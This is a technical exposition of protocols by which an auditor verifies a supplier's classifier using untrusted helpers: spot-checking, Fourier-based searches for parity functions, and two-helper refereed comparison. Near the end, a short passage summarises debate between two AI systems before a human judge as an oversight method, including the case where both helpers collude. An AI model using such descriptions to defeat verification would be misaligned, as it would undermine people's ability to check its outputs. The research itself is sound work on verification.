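The unlabelled patients must come from the population on which the hospital will use the classifier. If the probability of any event differs by up to 2 points between the archive and that population, the error of h can look 2 points too low and that of its best rival 2 points too high. The measured excess error can then be 4 points too low, which leaves only 1 point of a 5-point tolerance. Correct labels do not prevent this error, because the patients in the archive can still be unrepresentative.

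Testing for such a mismatch takes many samples. Bun and colleagues recall that deciding whether n yes-or-no measurements are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples if the test must detect every kind of deviation. For 999 measurements, that is about 10^150. Testing only for deviations that some classifier in a class can detect takes on the order of d/ε² points from the real population. An auditor with that many real patients can send them to the helper directly and doesn't need the archive.

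Even when everything else goes well, the auditor must still draw many unlabelled points itself. The number grows as d/ε², as it does in learning. A hospital with a few thousand stored blood samples has far fewer than the 6.4 million it would need. If the measurements depended on only ten underlying factors, as in the example of a simpler population, about 100,000 patients would be enough. The sharper form of uniform convergence for classifiers with low error would reduce the 6.4 million to about 2 million.

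The helper also has to label all of those patients, and no supplier would pay specialists to examine millions of people for one certificate. Delegation makes more sense when the supplier can produce labels cheaply at scale and the auditor cannot, as with a slow simulation or an automated laboratory test.

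## Classes that are too hard for the auditor to search

Delegated labelling gives the auditor millions of nearly correct labels, but the auditor still has to find the classifier in the class that fits them best. For some classes, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time, even with unlimited labels. The helper then has to search too, and the auditor needs a way to notice if the helper leaves out the best rival.

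### Parity functions

Suppose a device has 100 on-off switches and a lamp. The supplier owns the device and can try any setting of the switches, but the auditor has only a log of random settings and whether the lamp was on for each. A setting is a string of 100 bits, and its label is 1 if the lamp was on. The class consists of parity functions. Each parity function has a set T of switches and gives label 1 if an odd number of the switches in T are on. There are 2^100 such functions, about 10^30, and the VC dimension of the class is 100.

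If one parity function matches the lamp perfectly, it is easy to find. Each log entry gives an equation for whether an odd or even number of the switches in T were on, and slightly more than 100 entries are usually enough to solve for T by elimination, as in school algebra. Elimination fails if even a few percent of the labels don't fit, because each step adds equations together and the errors accumulate. Computer scientists call this harder problem learning parity with noise, and they widely believe that no fast algorithm can solve it from random labels.

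The obstacle is computing time, not the number of labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability divided among all 2^100 functions, about 58,000 log entries are enough to measure every function's error to within 2.5 points. But a computer that measured a billion billion errors per second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

The supplier can experiment with the device, so it could find the best parity function and name it in one short message. The auditor could then check that function's error with 2,950 log entries. However, a supplier who wants a classifier with 30% error to pass might not disclose a parity function with 10% error.

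### Fourier coefficients

Fourier analysis turns the search for good parity functions into a search for large numbers in a list. Write the labels as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label of the string x. The character χ_T is the parity function of T written in the same way, so χ_T(x) is +1 if an even number of the bits in T are 1 and −1 if an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient of f at T is an average over all strings:

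f̂(T) = average of f(x)·χ_T(x)

The product is +1 where the parity function is right and −1 where it is wrong, so the parity function's error is (1 − f̂(T))/2. If the coefficient is near −1, the opposite of the parity function has a small error. If the class contains the parity functions and their opposites, the best-in-class error is (1 − M)/2, where M is the largest absolute value of any coefficient.

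Take a lamp with three switches whose label is the parity of the first two bits, except at 111, where the label is flipped. It has eight coefficients:

| Set T | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.75 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3} | 0.25 each |
| the empty set, {1, 3} and {2, 3} | −0.25 each |

The parity function of {1, 2} is wrong on one string in eight, or 12.5%, which is (1 − 0.75)/2. The squares of the eight coefficients add up to 1. This is Parseval's identity, which holds for every function with labels +1 and −1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can be τ-heavy, meaning that they have size τ or more. Even with 100 switches, at most four coefficients can have size 0.5 or more.

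Every function is a sum of characters, each multiplied by its coefficient. A function is t-sparse if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero. For example, the majority vote of three bits is 4-sparse, with three coefficients of 0.5 and one of −0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues note that sparse functions form a broad class that includes decision trees.

Measuring one Fourier coefficient to within 0.05 takes about 2,950 random labels, the same as measuring an error to within 2.5 percentage points. The Fourier protocols assume that the inputs are spread evenly over all n-bit strings and that each string's label is fixed. They also require a helper who can find the label of any string. The hospital cannot use them because blood measurements are not evenly spread random bits.

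### Finding the heavy coefficients

In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a method for finding all the heavy coefficients with chosen label queries. To decide whether T contains switch i, the method takes a string x whose parity is known, flips bit i and queries the label of the new string. If T contains i, the flip changes the parity, so the label should differ from the known value. Each x gives one vote. In the three-switch example, seven of the eight strings give the right vote, and the eighth gives the wrong one because flipping its bit i produces 111.

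The auditor needs the parity function's value at x but doesn't know T. If it uses the label of x instead, both labels in the comparison may be wrong, and the majority vote is reliable only if the parity function errs on fewer than 25% of strings. Goldreich and Levin instead pick k random strings and try all 2^k ways of assigning values to them, one of which must be right. Strings can be added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and the value of a parity function at a sum of strings follows from its values at the separate strings. One guess for 16 strings therefore fixes the values at 65,535 sums, enough for a reliable vote on every switch. Wrong guesses produce useless sets, which the auditor can discard later by measuring their coefficients.

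### Hiding known examples in the queries

The auditor with the log cannot ask for the labels of flipped strings, so the helper has to supply them. Goldwasser and colleagues arrange the queries so that the auditor already knows some of the answers. One round of their protocol goes as follows:

1. The auditor takes m fresh log entries, secretly picks one switch i* at random and flips it in all m strings.
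2. The auditor takes all possible sums of the flipped strings, a collection called H. It describes H to the helper by sending randomly chosen strings that produce the same sums.
3. For every string in H and every switch i, the helper flips switch i and reports the label of the result.
4. Flipping i* a second time restores the original strings, so the m log entries are among the answers. The auditor rejects if any of them differs from the log.
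5. Otherwise, the auditor uses the helper's answers to run the vote for every guess, and adds the resulting sets to a list.

The helper sees only H, which gives no clue to which switch is i* or which strings came from the log.

The round can tolerate a small fraction of false answers. If a coefficient has size at least τ, the parity function or its opposite is correct on at least a 1/2 + τ/2 fraction of strings. So if the helper falsifies at most a τ/4 fraction of the answers for each switch, the correct vote still has a majority. With m log entries, where m is log₂(40n/τ⁴ + 1) rounded up, the round finds all the τ-heavy coefficients with probability at least 1/2.

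If the helper falsifies more than τ/4 of the answers for some switch, the auditor picks that switch as i* with probability 1/n and then catches a lie with probability at least τ/4. A single round therefore catches the helper with a probability of only about τ/(4n), or one in 800 for 100 switches and τ = 0.5, so the auditor runs about 3,460 rounds at δ = 5%. A helper who lies too much in nearly all of them will almost certainly fail a check, and a few rounds with honest enough answers suffice to find every heavy coefficient. The rounds can run in parallel, so the auditor and the helper exchange only two messages.

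At 16 log entries per round, this takes about 55,000 labels. The combined list may contain 450 million sets, but the auditor can estimate all their coefficients to within 0.05 from a fresh sample of about 19,000 labels. If no coefficient reaches 0.5, every parity function errs on at least about 25% of strings, which gives the auditor the lower bound on opt that the audit needs.

The helper reduces the auditor's computing time but not the number of labels needed. In principle, about 2,300 random labels are enough to measure all 2^100 coefficients to within 0.25, but doing so by trying every function would take too much computation. With the helper, the auditor counts about 10^15 votes, which a large computer can do. The helper answers about 23 billion queries, which is realistic only if the device is fast or a program can simulate it.

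Goldwasser and colleagues use the same list to learn a near-best t-sparse function. They set τ = ε/(4t), estimate every coefficient on the list from random labels, and add up the characters, weighted by these estimates. The error is the average squared difference between the function and the labels, and leaving out a character adds the square of its coefficient. The list may lack some of the t largest coefficients, but each missing one is smaller than ε/(4t), so together they add at most ε²/(16t). Useless sets on the list add little error, because their estimated coefficients are close to zero. In the published proof, the auditor draws new labels for each coefficient, and the total number of labels grows as n⁴·t¹⁰/ε¹¹, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on δ. This is polynomial in n but too large to be practical.

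### Removing the dependence on the number of inputs

Gur and colleagues observe that the helper can name the heavy coefficients, so the auditor only has to notice if one is missing. To do this, the auditor sorts all 2^n sets into groups at random. It picks s random strings and, for each set T and each string, records whether T contains an odd or even number of the positions where the string has a 1. Sets with the same record form a group. Two different sets land in the same group with probability 2^−s, so when s is large enough, all the heavy sets are probably in different groups.

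The auditor can then estimate the largest coefficient in a group without knowing which set it belongs to. Let x, y and z be random strings and w a random sum of the s strings. The average of

± f(x)·f(y)·f(z)·f(x + y + z + w)

equals the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients in the group. The sign depends on w and on the group, so the same labels serve for all groups. The fourth root of the sum is close to the largest coefficient if at most one coefficient in the group is heavy. Squares would not work as well, because many tiny coefficients can add up. For example, 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 have squares that sum to 1, but the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers is only 0.1.

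The helper sends the t sets that it claims have the largest coefficients, and the auditor measures those coefficients. If the helper left out a set with a larger coefficient, some group will have a large value even though it contains none of the listed sets, and the auditor rejects. The number of labels is polynomial in t/ε and does not depend on n.

This version still needs labels for chosen strings, so Gur and colleagues give a general way to use labels of random strings instead. To build a batch of q queries, the auditor puts a string from its own log in one of the q places, picked at random, and constructs the other queries around it. For the formula above, it can put a known string u in the last place by choosing x, y and w at random and setting z = u + x + y + w. The helper answers the batch, and the auditor checks the one answer it knows. A single wrong answer in a batch goes undetected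 with probability 1 − 1/q, so the auditor sends 200·q·ln(1/δ) batches. If the helper corrupts q·ln(1/δ) or more of them, the auditor catches it with probability at least 1 − δ. If it corrupts fewer, at least 199 out of 200 batches are correct, so the corrupted ones can't change the majority verdict.

The method requires each query, taken on its own, to look like a random example. The auditor must be able to construct the rest of the batch around any given string, and must choose all its queries before seeing any answers. Gur and colleagues leave open how to handle queries that depend on earlier answers.

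Whether the newer protocol needs fewer labels depends on the size of the problem. For coefficients of at least 0.5 and δ = 5%, the constants in the proof by Gur and colleagues give about 390 billion labels, compared with 55,000 for Goldwasser and colleagues' search with 100 switches. The number of labels that search needs grows slightly faster than the number of switches, n, and would reach 390 billion at about 300 million switches.

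Checking a helper against examples the auditor already has is also useful outside Fourier analysis. Couteau and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with the principle behind their own protocol for measuring a model's error rate. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies Fourier coefficients to claims about how much each training example influenced a model. Each string of bits represents a choice of training examples, and each query requires training a model, so the auditor's work is measured in training runs.

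### Functions of a few variables, and circuits

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of the n input bits. Gur and colleagues audit this class by estimating the best-in-class error, opt, directly. They start from a 2019 test that uses chosen queries to estimate how well the best k-junta fits the labels, without finding that junta. The helper proposes a junta h, and the auditor estimates opt and err(h) to within ε/6 each and accepts if the estimates differ by at most 2ε/3. With high probability, a classifier passes if its excess error is at most ε/3 and fails if it is more than ε. The test's queries are structured enough that the auditor can hide known examples among them, so it needs labels only for random inputs.

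The number of labels the auditor needs is about 2^k times a polynomial in k and 1/ε, regardless of n. Learning a near-best k-junta from scratch takes on the order of (2^k + k·log n)/ε² labels, so the helper can only remove the log n term, which is small unless n is enormous. The helper saves the auditor more work in the search. With 1,000 inputs and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose the relevant variables, and the helper searches these instead of the auditor. The auditor's computing time still grows at least as fast as 2^(k²), which is 33 million for k = 5 and 10^30 for k = 10.

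The guarantee is much weaker for a richer class, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and parity gates. Nobody knows how to learn near-best circuits in this class efficiently from labels of random examples alone, and an efficient method would also solve learning parity with noise. A 2017 algorithm learns them with chosen queries, and Gur and colleagues show how to hide random examples among those queries. The auditor's classifier then has an error of at most opt times a factor of order (log n)^(16D+8), where D is the circuit depth. The number of labels grows faster than any polynomial in n but more slowly than an exponential.

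This bound is too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. For a million inputs, a depth of 2 and a constant of 1, the factor is about 10^52, so the guarantee restricts the classifier only if opt is below 10^−52. An auditor could not use it to certify a classifier with 15% error. The result does show that interaction with a helper can overcome an obstacle that learners using only random labels have not overcome.

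### What a helper cannot do

For parity functions and juntas, the auditor can estimate opt with an honest helper that has only ordinary computing power. Gur and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this for more powerful classes. A helper with unlimited computing power would remove the difficulty, but no real supplier has that. For circuits, they ask whether a protocol could reach an error of opt + ε instead of a multiple of opt.

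Other limits hold for any helper. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, study tasks in which the auditor must tell one known case from many alternatives, such as coin-flip labels from labels that follow some parity function. They prove that a helper cannot reduce the number of queries if the auditor could imitate what an honest helper would do in the known case. The auditor could then run the protocol alone, simulating a helper whose data come from the known case, and solve the task without help. The proof extends Mutreja and Shafer's argument for the lower bound of √d/ε² labels to other kinds of data access.

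Some auditors cannot see individual labels and can only ask for statistics, such as the approximate share of settings in which the first switch and the lamp were both on. Caro and colleagues show that such an auditor needs a number of queries exponential in n to find a near-best parity function, even if the helper sees individual labelled examples. This is because each statistic is nearly the same for labels set by coin flips as for labels set by almost every parity function.

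Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol does not contradict this result, because their auditor hides individual strings with fixed labels among the queries, which an auditor with only statistics cannot do.

Caro and colleagues also consider an auditor whose quantum computer can measure only one copy of an unknown quantum state at a time. For several tasks, a helper who can measure many copies together does not reduce the number of copies this auditor needs if the auditor can send only ordinary bits. For one of these tasks, an auditor who can send quantum states needs only a constant number of copies, down from the order of the square root of the state's dimension.

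## Two helpers who dispute each other

A lone helper has no reason to name a classifier that beats its own, and for the hospital's linear classifiers, the auditor has no known practical way to notice the omission. The hospital could instead invite one of the supplier's competitors, who gains if the supplier's classifier fails. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies this arrangement. Two helpers each back a classifier, and the auditor has to pick the one with the lower error. At least one helper is honest, but the auditor does not know which.

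### Settling one disputed label

The simplest protocol assumes fixed labels and an auditor who can ask for the label of any point it has drawn:

1. The auditor draws random unlabelled patients and sends them to both helpers.
2. Each helper returns a label for every patient.
3. The auditor accepts every label on which the helpers agree.
4. At the first patient on whom they differ, the auditor obtains the diagnosis itself. From then on, it uses only the labels of the helper who was right.
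5. The auditor picks the classifier that makes fewer mistakes on the resulting list.

One label is enough because one of the two helpers never lies. If the helpers agree on a label, it is correct. If they disagree, the auditor diagnoses one disputed case to find out which helper is lying, then takes the remaining labels from the honest one. The auditor therefore ends up with a correct list, however long it is. With only one helper, the auditor would not know where on the list to look for a lie.

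With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen classifier's error is at most η above the better one's. This takes on the order of log(1/δ)/η² unlabelled patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 14,000 are enough for η = 2.5 percentage points and δ = 5%. The helpers only have to label patients on whom the two classifiers disagree. If the classifiers err on 15% and 10% of patients, each helper labels at most 740 patients and the auditor labels one.

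### When both classifiers are almost perfect

An additive margin doesn't help compare two very small error rates. Take a device with 30 switches and a lamp, whose roughly one billion switch settings are equally common. Two classifiers predict whether the lamp is on, and they disagree on 5,000 settings. One is wrong on 1,000 of these and the other on 4,000, and neither makes other mistakes. Their error rates are about one and four in a million. A random draw gives a setting they disagree on about once in 215,000 times, so collecting a few hundred such settings would take nearly 100 million draws.

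Canetti and colleagues let the helpers produce these settings and give the auditor a way to check that they are a fair sample. The check uses a protocol they call certifiable sum, which here counts the settings in the disagreement region. One helper, the claimant, states the total and splits it into the settings with switch 1 off and those with switch 1 on. The auditor checks that the parts add up to the total and asks the opponent to name a part that is wrong. The claimant then splits that part by switch 2, and so on. After 30 rounds one setting remains, and the auditor runs both classifiers on it.

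If the claimed total is false, at least one part is false at every stage, so an honest opponent can lead the auditor to a setting where the auditor can see that the claim is false. If the total is true and the claimant is honest, the opponent has no false part to point to. The helpers then swap roles, and the auditor keeps a total that the opponent could not refute. An honest opponent finds a lie in one descent, whereas the auditor needs many random descents in the single-helper halving procedure of Couteau and colleagues.

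To draw a random setting from the region, the auditor picks a random number from 1 to 5,000, say 3,127, and a helper names the setting at that position in a fixed order. The auditor confirms that the classifiers disagree on that setting, then uses a certified sum to confirm that exactly 3,126 settings in the region come before it. When inputs are not equally common, the auditor instead picks a random cumulative probability, and a helper names the input at which the running total passes it. The auditor must be able to look up the probability of any single input.

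The sample needed is small because the better classifier wins clearly inside the disagreement region. Let a be the share of the region on which the better classifier g is wrong. With two possible labels, the other classifier h is wrong on the remaining 1 − a. Mistakes that both make elsewhere only bring the ratio of their errors closer to 1. So if err(h) is more than 1 + ε times err(g), then

1 − a > (1 + ε)·a, and therefore a < 1/(2 + ε)

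Here ε is a relative margin, not a number of percentage points. The auditor only has to tell a from one half, which requires on the order of 1/ε² sampled points, however rare they are in the population. With the constants in the proof and δ = 5%, a factor of 2 requires about 430 points and a factor of 1.1 about 21,000. Both helpers label the points, and the auditor again settles at most one dispute. The auditor can also delegate running the classifiers and looking up probabilities in the same way, so it makes a single lookup of any kind in the whole protocol. If the helpers cannot find labels, the auditor has to label the sampled points itself.

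A single helper could hide the few settings that matter. Canetti and colleagues note that matching this precision with one helper would require labels for almost every possible input.

When nobody can look up the probabilities, the auditor can get a mixed guarantee. The auditor draws on the order of (1 + 1/ε²)/η unlabelled points, keeps the ones on which the classifiers disagree, and has the helpers label on the order of 1 + 1/ε² of those. The chosen classifier's error is then at most (1 + ε) times the lower error, plus η.

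### Predictions that can be wrong by different amounts

Suppose we replace the classifiers with models that predict how many nights a patient will stay in hospital, and measure error as the average number of nights by which a prediction is off. A single 300-night error on one patient can outweigh hundreds of small mistakes, and a sample drawn uniformly from the disagreement region will probably not include that patient.

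The auditor therefore samples each patient in proportion to the patient's probability times the distance between the two predictions. If the predictions are 300 nights apart, at least one must be far from the truth. For each sampled patient, the auditor divides each model's error by the sum of the two errors, then picks the model with the smaller average share.

The guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε. If the better model's average miss is L and the other model's is more than (3 + ε)·L, their predictions are on average more than (2 + ε)·L apart, because the distance between them is at least the difference between their misses. This average distance is the denominator in the sampling weights, and the better model's average share is at most L divided by it, which is less than 1/(2 + ε) and therefore below one half. If the better model misses by one night on average, the auditor may still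 choose one that misses by three.

### What the auditor and the helpers cannot avoid

These savings depend on the auditor being able to ask about a disputed point. Canetti and colleagues prove that an auditor who gets only random labelled samples needs on the order of 1/η of them, even with two helpers. Suppose the two helpers' classifiers differ only on one type of patient, who makes up a share η of the population, and the true labels match one classifier exactly. The dishonest helper acts as an honest one would if its classifier were the perfect one, so the auditor can't tell which helper is honest until it draws a patient of that type. To be right 95% of the time, the auditor needs about 45 labels when η is 5% and about 2,300 when η is 0.1%.

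A similar bound applies to an auditor who can ask for any label but does not know how common each input is. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on a different rare input, and only one of those inputs ever occurs, with probability η. Even if the auditor knows every label in advance, it has to draw on the order of 1/η points to see which input occurs. These draws need no labels, so the bound does not conflict with the one-label protocol. But it rules out a purely relative guarantee for the hospital, where nobody can state the probability of a particular set of blood measurements.

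In general, the honest helper's work for the relative guarantee grows exponentially with the number of bits in an input. Canetti and colleagues call this number d, but it is unrelated to the VC dimension. A computer can handle a billion settings, but not the 2^100 settings of a device with 100 switches. If the helpers can only run the classifiers, the work grows this fast because two classifiers may differ on just two settings, and finding one of them means trying a large share of all settings.

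The obstacle remains even if the auditor can read the classifiers' code. Suppose we want to know whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true, a problem that computer scientists believe takes exponential time in the worst case. We can build two classifiers, one that answers 1 when the formula is true and variable 1 is on, and one that answers 1 when the formula is true and variable 1 is off. A coin flip decides which of them supplies the true labels. If some setting makes the formula true, the classifiers differ and exactly one has zero error, so the auditor must find that one to meet a relative guarantee. If no setting does, the classifiers are identical and the auditor's choice matches the coin only half the time. Anyone who could run the protocol quickly could therefore solve the problem by repeating it a few times and checking how often the choice matches the coin.

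The helpers have less work if each classifier depends on at most j of the inputs and the helpers know which ones. They then need to try only about 2^(2j) combinations. For j = 10, that is about a million, even if the device has 1,000 switches.

### The verdict depends on the rival

The guarantee covers only the two classifiers that the helpers present. To certify the supplier's classifier h against the whole class, the auditor needs a challenger whose rival g is itself close to the best. If g's error is at most opt + γ and h wins the comparison with a margin of η, then

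err(h) ≤ err(g) + η ≤ opt + γ + η

With a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital could set γ and η to 2.5 points each. Suppose h errs on 15% of patients and the best linear classifier errs on 9%, so h should fail. A capable challenger has many patient records of its own and finds a linear classifier with an error of 10%. The 5-point gap between h and this classifier is twice the margin, so the auditor picks the challenger's classifier with probability at least 95%, using one label.

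A weaker challenger searches the same class and finds no classifier with error below 18%. The auditor correctly finds that h, at 15%, is better than this rival, and certifies h even though its error is 6 points above the best in the class. Every label on the list was right and the challenger was honest. More labels would not prevent the mistake, because they would only confirm that h is better than the rival.

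The challenger's failure would not be surprising. At the best known rates, with the constant set to 1, coming within 2.5 points of an error of 9% takes about 144,000 labels. Even with those labels, the search may take too long. The kind of access a challenger has can matter more than effort. A challenger who can experiment with the 100-switch device can find its best parity function, but one with only a log of random settings has no known fast way to do so.

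h can lose the comparison and still be within the tolerance. If h errs on 15% of examples and the best classifier in the class errs on 12%, a good challenger wins even though h's excess error is only 3 points. The auditor should therefore look at the size of the measured gap as well as who won.

The hospital can improve its chances by inviting several challengers. Each settled dispute eliminates at least one liar, so with ten challengers and the supplier, the auditor needs at most ten labels if at least one of the eleven is honest. If nobody finds a better rival, that is evidence for h, and it is stronger when the challengers are more capable and have more to gain.

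An auditor with enough computing power doesn't need a near-best rival, because the two helpers can label the roughly 6.4 million random patients needed for learning and the auditor can then search the class itself. Since all the labels are correct, the auditor needs one label instead of the 443 spot checks required with a single helper. The auditor could also have both helpers run a named training program on the labeled patients. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how to settle a dispute about such a run. The auditor compares short fingerprints of the two helpers' intermediate results, narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, and recomputes only that operation. The certificate then compares h only with what the program produced.

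### If the honest helper errs or both helpers lie

The one-label result assumes that the honest helper makes no errors. If it mislabels 1% of the 740 patients, or about seven, a dishonest helper who happens to be right about the first disputed patient wins the dispute and supplies all the remaining labels. Even two honest helpers running the same program can get different results, because, as Arun and colleagues point out, different graphics chips add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. They wrote software that fixes the order, but it makes a language model with about a billion parameters take about 60% longer to run.

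If the honest helper sometimes makes mistakes, the auditor can settle several randomly chosen disputes and side with whichever helper is right more often. Unlucky sampling could shrink the measured gap from 5 points to 2.5, but a liar would still have to falsify about 37 of the 740 labels to hide it. If the honest helper makes seven mistakes, settling five random disputes leaves about a 3% chance of siding with the liar.

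Truly noisy labels are harder to handle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies two AI systems that argue before a human judge whose answers vary. One system states the probability that a person would answer yes at each step of its argument, and the other may challenge one step. The judge then collects many answers to that one question and compares the frequency of yes answers with the stated probability. The number of answers needed does not depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of a factor that measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the probabilities. With the published constants and a factor of 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers.

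Even with better constants, this approach would not help the hospital. Suppose the helpers report the probability of disease for each patient type. If the classifiers disagree on 25% of patients, reports that are 5 points apart can shift the measured gap between the classifiers by 2.5 points, which is the whole margin. Finding out which of two such reports is right takes about 2,950 independent labels for one patient type, whereas comparing the classifiers directly takes 740.

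If both helpers lie and their lists agree, the auditor sees no dispute and never asks for a label. Arun and colleagues state the same limitation for computations: when every helper is dishonest, the procedure accepts a wrong answer. Canetti and colleagues argue that strategic helpers with opposed interests will behave well if the auditor pays for winning classifiers and exposed lies, and heavily penalises proven falsehoods. A helper who wins one dispute may have lied elsewhere, so the auditor can ask the loser to point out a false answer in the winner's list and check it with one more label. These incentives fail if the supplier can pay the challenger more than the auditor does.

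Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that two equally able helpers, one of them truthful, may not exist. They show that one helper is enough for a computation whose result does not change when a small share of the answers is false. The number of checks the auditor makes is then on the order of one over that share. For a computation whose result depends on every answer, they cite a proof that no efficient protocol with one helper works in general.

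Comparing the hospital's two classifiers is a problem of the robust kind. A single untrusted helper would have to falsify about 37 of the 740 labels to hide the gap, so an auditor who checks about 60 labels at random would catch the lie with 95% probability. The same 60 checks protect against two helpers who collude. The challenger's labels therefore save the hospital only a few dozen diagnoses, and the challenger's main contribution is the rival classifier.
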